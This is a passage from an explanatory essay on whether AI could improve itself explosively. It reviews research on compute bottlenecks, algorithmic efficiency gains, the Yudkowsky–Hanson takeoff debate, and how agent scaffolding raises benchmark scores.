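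*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) reports the most widely discussed experiment, which is also one of the smallest. Researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between areas of the brain. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. That suggests they hadn't thought much about their essays, but it isn't evidence of damage, since someone who divides with a calculator presumably uses less of the brain too.

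Together, these experiments suggest that people don't learn the steps an assistant does for them. The same is true of paper, which is why schools still make children memorize multiplication tables. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to people who use an assistant for years. Engelbart cared about the ability of the person and the tools together, and by this measure a student who does better with an assistant has improved. Recursive self-improvement also needs only the combination to get better at making tools. But if the person contributes less and less, most of the improvement must come from the assistant.

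### What the tools have left unchanged

Some limits on human thought have barely changed. Nelson Cowan concluded in a 2001 review that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. Training lets them pack more into each item but hardly increases the number of items. A chess master, for example, sees a familiar group of pieces as one item. Someone with access to a library of millions of facts can still consider only a few of them together.

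Writing and computers haven't made neurons faster either. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and few neurons fire more than a few hundred times per second.

People also still spend many years learning what others already know, and that time has grown. Benjamin Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that the age at which people produced great inventions and Nobel-winning research rose by about six years over the twentieth century, mainly because they started contributing later. Books and computers have made knowledge much easier to find, but each new researcher can still learn it only as fast as a human brain allows.

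## Why faster chips and better algorithms speed up an AI but not a human

With a faster computer, a chip engineer's simulation that used to run overnight may finish before lunch, but the engineer still takes just as long to understand the results. An AI that designed chips would itself run on chips, so faster ones would speed up both the simulation and the AI's thinking about it. Better algorithms also help the AI more than the engineer. A faster way to sort records saves the engineer some waiting, but a more efficient way to do the calculations inside a language model lets that model do all of its work with less computation.

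An AI can gain from better technology by at least five routes:

| Route | What better chips add | What better algorithms add | For a human researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed (each copy thinks faster) | Faster calculation and memory | Fewer calculations per step | Neurons keep their speed |
| More copies | More machines to run them on | Less computing power per copy | A new researcher takes decades |
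| Cheaper inference (running a trained model), which allows longer thought on each problem | Cheaper calculations | Fewer calculations per answer | Longer hours, up to a point |
| Larger models | More computing power for training and use | More ability from the same training | Brain size is fixed |
| Direct copying of what was learned | Little | Little | Years of teaching |

Copying depends least on better chips or algorithms. A trained model's knowledge is in a file of numbers, so a new copy starts with all of it. But developers generally can't load those numbers into a model with a different design, so a redesigned successor has to learn again, although it can learn partly from its predecessor's output.

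The other four routes can use either chips or algorithms, but algorithms reach the AI much sooner. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, developers can use better software in their research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The same paper estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

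Running more copies of an AI may be a poor substitute for making it more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard growth model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his own model separates capability, the share of research tasks an AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Adding copies doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. And if an AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips must do more work. In his model, whether progress can keep accelerating depends on whichever of capability and efficiency improves more slowly.

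### The fivefold limit

Suppose a design job takes 100 hours, and tools can speed up 80 hours of the work. Even infinitely fast tools would leave the other 20 hours, so the job would go at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, and it also limited the gain from Yudkowsky's thousandfold-faster researchers.

Much of a human designer's remaining 20 hours is thinking, which faster chips don't shorten. They do shorten an AI designer's thinking, because it runs on them. If 15 of those hours are thinking and 5 are waiting for a physical test, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 5 times to 20 times for the AI. It can't go higher because the test still takes 5 hours.

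The figure of five also assumes that the proportions of the work can't change. In practice, a team with almost free simulations would run many more of them and spend less time deliberating over each design. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra work of one kind is useless without more of the other, and as σ rises, one can increasingly make up for a shortage of the other. If AI can do a share a of the tasks and its labour becomes unlimited, the most that research can speed up in Tadepalli's model is

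(1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ))

With a = 0.8 and σ = 0, this gives a speedup limit of 5. With the same a and his central value of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 62, which still allows a large speedup.

### Engineers running on their own chips

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* answers readers who said that chip design was already recursive because engineers use computers. He proposed testing whether a feedback loop is strong by changing the level of the technology and seeing how much the rate of improvement changes. He guessed that computing power, instead of doubling every 18 months, would double every 19 if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and every 17 if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how they worked.

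One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, though he admitted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He had no inside knowledge of Intel, and a difference of one month looks too small for an industry that relies heavily on design software, but his comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure.

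Now suppose the engineers are uploads, meaning software copies of human brains, and run on the chips they design. Chips from six doublings in the future would let them think and work 64 times faster, so they would improve chips 64 times faster in calendar time. Each improvement in chips would therefore greatly speed up the next.

Suppose each doubling takes the engineers 18 months of their own time. As in Solomonoff's loop, each doubling then takes half as long by the calendar as the one before: 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, adding up to 36. Yudkowsky writes the continuous version as

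dy/dt = e^y

where t is calendar time and y is the time the engineers experience, in suitable units. Its solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C. (With 18-month doublings, that happens after about 26 months instead of 36, because the engineers gain from each small improvement without waiting for a full doubling.)

He assumed that robots and sensors would speed up along with the engineers. Suppose instead that fabricating the chips always takes 3 months of each cycle, while the rest of the cycle, initially 15 months, halves each time.

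| Doubling | Months if everything speeds up | Months if fabrication always takes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 9 | 10.5 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 4th | 2.25 | 4.9 |
| 5th | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 10th | 0.04 | 3.03 |
| All doublings together | 36 | no finite total |

The length of each cycle now approaches three months, so growth ends up exponential, with no date at which it would become infinite, as with Solomonoff's three-month minimum. After five years, the uploads have doubled the speed of their chips ten times, making them about 1,000 times as fast, whereas engineers with ordinary brains would have made them about 10 times as fast.

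The result depends heavily on how long the fixed step takes. If fabrication took 15 of the original 18 months, successive cycles would take 18, 16.5 and 15.75 months, approaching 15, so running on their own chips would hardly help the engineers.

Yudkowsky considered a different kind of delay, in which chips stop improving until engineers have spent ten years on a hard problem. Engineers thinking at 64 times normal speed would finish those ten years of work in about eight weeks. Speeding up their thinking further would shorten this delay even more, but it would not shorten a delay caused by a slow factory.

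He called the story unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them better. He noted that a chimpanzee can't do in a hundred years what a human does in 95, although the two species share about 95% of their genes. In the comments, Hanson complained that the model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. The most obvious are factories and equipment, which the fixed 3 months represent.

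### What AI research has to wait for

An AI that improves software doesn't need a chip factory for each new version, but it has to find out whether its ideas work. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it isn't clear how far that can go.

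Experiments also use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a public product, and 10% for the final training of released models.

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers think using the same kind of chips that run their experiments, so a company that runs more copies of them has less computing power left to test their ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought this was worthwhile, but the share may have been tiny at the start, and OpenAI didn't publish the amounts.

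Software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if a large increase in AI labour can make up for limited experiments. Otherwise, the extra AI researchers will mostly wait for results.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace labour with computing power, using the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have started using far more computing per employee. The slope of that response is σ. If σ is above 1, labour and computing can substitute for each other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer one limits progress.

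Data on headcounts, wages and chip rental prices for 27 combinations of company and year gave a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced a company's total computing power with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models. Researchers may need experiments that large because results from small models may not carry over. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

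The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing falls to a quarter of its price while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs 25 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing throughout this period. If computing power is what matters, they were shifting their spending toward something that had become cheaper, as people do when it can replace other things they buy. But if large experiments are what matter, the price was rising, and people spend a growing share on something more expensive when they can't manage without it.

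The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for the split between research and training, from OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second estimate fits the data almost perfectly. In the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments use nine times as much compute as final training. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but nobody outside the companies seems to know the ratio well.

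Epoch AI had approached the question through other industries. It pointed to a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which it thought low enough to stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He worked out how fast software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's computing power, if the two carry equal weight in research:

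| σ between labour and computing | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 5 to 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson thinks a maximum speed below 10 is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could do so much, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1. But an intuition about the maximum speed is equivalent to an intuition about σ, so a sceptic can accept the lower maximum, as he acknowledges.

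His other arguments are better. Studies of manufacturing cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while AI could change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. With more efficient algorithms, experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them.

That last argument fails if only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, since those models keep growing. Davidson replies that the world could run fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that large experiments weren't a hard limit. But the number of researchers was also rising quickly, so it doesn't show that progress would continue if that number stopped growing. Davidson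 put the chance of a software explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40%.

The middle case, σ = 1, has no ceiling, but computing still matters. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. In this case AI labour supplies only a third of the research input, which cuts the returns ratio λ/β to a third of its value and puts all their estimates of the ratio below 1. Davidson and Houlden gave labour half the weight and got a returns exponent of 1.05. Assuming a third instead, based on company budgets, and leaving their other numbers unchanged would lower the exponent to 0.95 and change the forecast from slow acceleration to slow decline.

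Tadepalli's 2026 estimates are also close to the threshold. He drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for his model, and 49% of them produced an explosion. His calculation covers the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out experiments and training, so it can't show whether either would slow the process.

### A direct test, and what it leaves open

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how far better judgment can replace experiments. They built eight AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one high-end chip. A person or an AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent always ran the experiments. A model's multiplier would be 2 if it took 20 hours of chip time to reach the score that the best human expert reached in 40.

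Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. So choosing experiments well saved a lot of computing power in these tasks. The effect of thinking for longer was less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain.

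The tasks were small and had quick, reliable scores, which made it easy to learn from each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the best final score, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends make sense if each gain takes many more experiments than the last. A software explosion would need AI to keep finding these gains on the same chips.

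A decisive study would vary labour and computing power separately inside a leading company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each, or varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

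In the middle case, with labour counting for a third, doubling the researchers would raise research output by 26%, doubling the computing by 59%, and doubling both by 100%. If each change alone raised output by much less, but both together still doubled it, computing would be a tighter bottleneck than the middle case assumes. The experiment would have to vary the ratio of researchers to computing by far more than a factor of two, because the ceilings in Davidson's table start to differ only with such large changes.

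It would also have to be repeated as models grow. If finding an equally useful improvement takes ten times as much computing when the largest models are ten times bigger, Whitfill and Wu's second version is more accurate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from the limited data that a software explosion wouldn't be possible in that case. If researchers can keep using small experiments to predict what works in large models, extra AI labour is worth much more. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, but checking a prediction in a large model requires a full-size training run, which very few organizations can afford.

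## Where the gains of deep learning came from

Deep learning gives skeptics an obvious reply to Yudkowsky. AI systems improved enormously in the 2010s and early 2020s without redesigning their own thinking. People bought more chips, collected more text and trained bigger models. On this account, AI advanced much as farming and industry did, because people kept improving its inputs.

To test the reply, we have to separate three sources of progress. Developers can train the same kind of model with more computing power and data. They can also invent a learning method that produces a better model from the same inputs. Third, an AI can redesign the learning method. Yudkowsky's loop requires the third source, which contributed very little before 2024 because people did nearly all the designing. We still have to decide how to divide the credit between scale and human invention, and whether more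 scale counts as a change to the thinker.

### Compute for a fixed score

Researchers separate gains due to scale from gains due to invention by choosing a score and working out how much computation each method needs to reach it. If a method from 2015 needs 100 units and one from 2020 needs 25, switching to the newer method has the same effect as a fourfold increase in computing power. Any further improvement from using more than 25 units comes from scale.

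Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They couldn't retrain them all, so they fitted an equation to the models' test results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that each parameter and each word of text became more effective at a steady yearly rate, and found the rate that fitted best. By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

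At that rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Computing budgets grew about a million-fold over the same years. That is about 14 doublings from algorithms and 20 from scale. Ho and colleagues instead calculated how much each factor had lowered the loss, and attributed 60 to 95% of the reduction to scale. For example, larger models and more text accounted for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3.

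These figures support the skeptics, although doubling in efficiency every eight months is still substantial progress for algorithms. But the calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. Ho and his co-authors warned that this assumption might be wrong, and pointed out that their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

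### One invention that pays more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent (an "ablation"), and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the gains should have made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as a typical design from before 2017, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including rough published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times too small.

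Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. Before 2017, a leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which replaced it, compares each word directly with the words before it. In both designs the loss falls towards a floor of about 1.9 as the amount of computation, C, grows. The distance above the floor was:

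- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

Setting the two formulas equal shows that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation, even though the exponents look similar. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352.

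The other gain that depends on scale came from balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into bigger models. With 100 times the computing power, their rule gives a model about 29 times as large, trained on about 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should each grow tenfold for the same increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from this correction by assuming that developers had followed the earlier rule, which isn't certain.

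| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

(The shares use logarithms, because the gains multiply.)

For very small models, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

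The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. If developers invented nothing new and kept training one modern type of transformer with ever more computing power, its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have been one invention whose benefits grew with computing power. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that if every model had used the same modest amount of computation, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, instead of every 7. Even then, most of the progress would have come from the switch to transformers.

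The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest LSTMs in the experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation at which the table applies. If the gap between the two exponents is off by up to 25% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the earlier 22,000. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers, while few have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap between the two architectures. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

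Some of their 12% for everything else may also depend on scale. They counted mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other papers that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large models, and growing.

### Twice as efficient each year, or twenty times

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that put the halving time between six and eight months, or a gain of three or four times a year. Other estimates of the gain are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale to compare models over a longer period. Aaron Scher of MIRI instead picked fixed scores and tracked how little computation models needed to reach them. Epoch AI's *The least understood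 driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, collects these results and adds its author's own guess.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (10 or 20 by other methods) | 2 to 50 |
| Newsletter essay from Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
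| Scher, MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

A gain of 3 times a year compounds to 243 times over five years, and a gain of 20 times a year compounds to 3.2 million times.

The higher figures depend on a small number of models whose training computation is often uncertain. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. This is probably because OpenAI already had better software than xAI. If the difference were instead a month of progress, software would be getting 244 million times more efficient each year. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues treated all companies' software as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could seriously bias their estimate that efficiency triples each year, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

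A tenfold gain every year is also hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The newsletter's author doubts that the differences in design could explain so much. Dependence on scale may explain part of the gain, and better training text much of the rest.

### Better text and AI-written text

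Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contribution of training text directly. They took one published recipe for building a model and one collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest budget, the improvement in text helped as much as 12 times the computing power would have, and the improvement in recipes as much as 3.7 times.

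The 2019 collection of text contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would help a model learn.

Careful data selection probably helps small models more than large ones, because small models have little room for useless text. Patel and Han also think that their measure leaves out the main benefit of better recipes, which was to stop very large training runs from failing. An invention that makes a hundredfold larger run possible may show no benefit in an experiment on small models. Their result is good evidence that "algorithmic progress" includes a lot of work on data, but the ratio of 12 to 3.7 may not hold for the largest models.

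AI systems contributed to some of these gains. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. Developers also train models on text that other AI systems wrote. But efficiency estimates usually leave out the computation used for the larger model, so they overstate the gain. Distillation also mostly reproduces existing abilities with less computation. In both cases, AI supplies training material for its successor, which is a much smaller contribution than redesigning how the successor learns.

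### What reinforcement learning for reasoning added

None of these estimates fully accounts for the biggest change since 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes out a long series of steps, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training computation. Reasoning models also use more computation per answer. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, a model had to write exponentially more text for its score to rise linearly.

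Forethought considers this kind of training probably the largest single source of improvement in recent years. But invention alone is hard to credit for the gains, because a model that never gets an answer right has no successes to learn from, and earlier training had made models good enough to earn some reward from the start. For this reason, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, treats it as partly a breakthrough in data. Reinforcement learning also seems to stop helping small models much sooner than large ones, so its benefit probably depends on scale too, though nobody has measured this as cleanly as Gundlach's team did for transformers.

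This method looks more like self-improvement than any other in use, because the model learns from reasoning it produced itself. But the learning rule and the answer checks come from outside the model, so the process does not change how the model learns.

### How Yudkowsky revised his view

In a September 2021 written exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He had made a similar admission about AlphaGo in 2017. He concluded that reality could be more extreme than either he or Hanson had expected, and he didn't move towards Hanson's position in either case. The Go programs had improved very fast without redesigning themselves, so such gains didn't require recursion.

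In the 2021 exchange, he was nearly certain that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself to superintelligence, but he thought it merely possible that AI ability would first rise a lot just because developers trained larger models for longer. He added that methods that scale easily will probably produce interesting systems first, so developers are more likely to push those methods past the threshold for self-improvement.

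He also thought that deep learning had produced a shallow kind of generality. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as saying that GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero covered many tasks because developers had trained them on very large data sets, but that they had memorized fairly shallow patterns and were neither as smart nor as deeply general as a chimpanzee. He still expected a jump when someone found the missing idea, just as the Wright brothers succeeded by building a plane that could fly rather than a larger version of one that couldn't. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it, so progress should speed up noticeably before any explosion.

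The judgment about shallowness looks weaker now. Later language models have helped produce claimed proofs of long-standing conjectures, so more training, better data and reinforcement learning seem to have supplied much of what GPT-3 lacked. An idea could still be missing, but the failures of current systems now give less support to Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump.

His revision also weakens the 2008 argument more than he acknowledges. Recursion was that argument's main reason to expect AI to behave differently from earlier technology. If AI advanced this fast while people were still redesigning it, its speed so far isn't evidence of what will happen when an AI does the redesigning. That speed does count against Hanson's expectation that progress would need thousands of small insights, since a single design change may have been worth a factor of several hundred. But the transformer's inventors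 at Google published it and others copied it, as Hanson would have predicted.

### Is a larger model a larger thinker?

In their reply, the skeptics treat computing power and data as outside the thinker, like the books in a scholar's library. This doesn't fit a language model, because training uses both to set the numbers that make up the model. A faster computer doesn't change a chip engineer's brain, but a developer who spends 100 times as much on training gets a different model, usually one with many more parameters.

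Training alone wouldn't count as a change to the thinker's algorithms by Yudkowsky's 2008 standard, because a model that trains for longer still learns by the same rules, as a brain does. Adding parameters is more like growing a larger brain. Biology suggests that size can matter a great deal, but unevenly. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little visible difference, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

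The history of deep learning shows that improving the thinker has depended on outside supplies, not that AI can advance without improving the thinker. Larger training runs need more chips, buildings and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms increase an AI's abilities only if there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, automated researchers could produce a huge advance in algorithms, but AI would hardly improve until more chips and electricity were available.

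The dependence on scale also affects estimates of whether software progress would accelerate by itself. Eth and Davidson pointed out that some of these estimates assume software efficiency triples each year, which they considered too low. If the true gain is tenfold, the returns to research look several times higher and an explosion more likely. But if much of the growth came from larger training runs, some of the gains attributed to research in those estimates came from spending on computing. The newsletter's author thinks the second correction matters more, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%, near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10 to 40%.

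Forethought points out that the same evidence could make an explosion more likely. If some algorithms work well only in very large models, each increase in computing power lets researchers test algorithms they couldn't test before and makes the good ones easier to recognize. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100. The timing of a limit on computing power therefore matters. If computing power stopped growing only after another large expansion, automated researchers might find many improvements that wouldn't help today's models.

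Better data could make AI progress less dependent on factories. Epoch AI's essay notes that AI abilities had recently improved for a year with little growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Patel and Han that automated researchers could improve data faster by training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever helped. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it. However, most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were different selections from the same web pages, and choosing more carefully from a fixed supply can help only so much. Further gains would need new data, and Patel and Han didn't test how far AI-written text can provide it.

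## Scaffolding, tool use and retrieval: where an AI ends and its tools begin

Bigger training runs and better training text change a language model. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and improve its scaffolding, the software that uses its outputs to carry out long tasks. An AI can rewrite that software far more easily than it can retrain itself, and since 2023 several research teams have built agents that rewrite their own scaffolding. These agents already improve themselves if the scaffolding is part of the AI, but if it is a tool, they are doing something closer to what Intel's engineers do with their design software.

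### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Suppose a programmer asks an agent built on such a model to fix a bug. The agent's control program gives the model the request and a list of tools, and the model outputs a command to search the code for a function. The control program runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the control program ends the loop.

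*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent as

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold has several parts, which developers can improve separately:

| Part | What it contributes | How it can improve | Retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text so far into the next words | More or better training | Yes |
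| Context | The text the model can see on one step | Clearer instructions, better choice of what to keep | No |
| Retrieved documents | Facts looked up for the task | A larger or better indexed library | Little or none |
| Memory files | Notes kept between steps or tasks | Better notes, easier to find | No |
| Tools | Searching, editing files, running code | New or better tools | No, though training can help the model use them |
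| Control program | When to call the model, retry or stop | Rewritten code | No |

The same frozen model can therefore power a weak agent or a strong one. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, notes that the scaffold affects what the model sees, what it can do and whether its errors spread. If two agents differ in both model and scaffold, comparing their behaviour can't show whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference.

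### How much the outer parts matter

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses such gains as equivalent increases in training computation. If giving a model a calculator improves its test score as much as training it with five times the computation would, the calculator's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of running the model |
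|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text | Over 43 on one text-prediction test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches among solutions | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |
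| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | Over 26 on one mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments on models that are now several years old. Each figure applies only to the tests used. Giving a model a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a 20-fold increase in training would, without improving its poetry at all, whereas more training tends to help with nearly everything.

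A much more recent comparison held the model fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (another word for scaffolding) and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness is minimal, works the same way for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarizes long conversations instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that ARC Prize's official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves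 once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best score with the Standard harness. But the Provider Adapter only kept what Astra had already worked out and didn't teach it how to play. The same kind of help left GPT-5.6 Sol far below 99.9%. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the newer model accounts for about 55 points of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, and the better harness for another 37.

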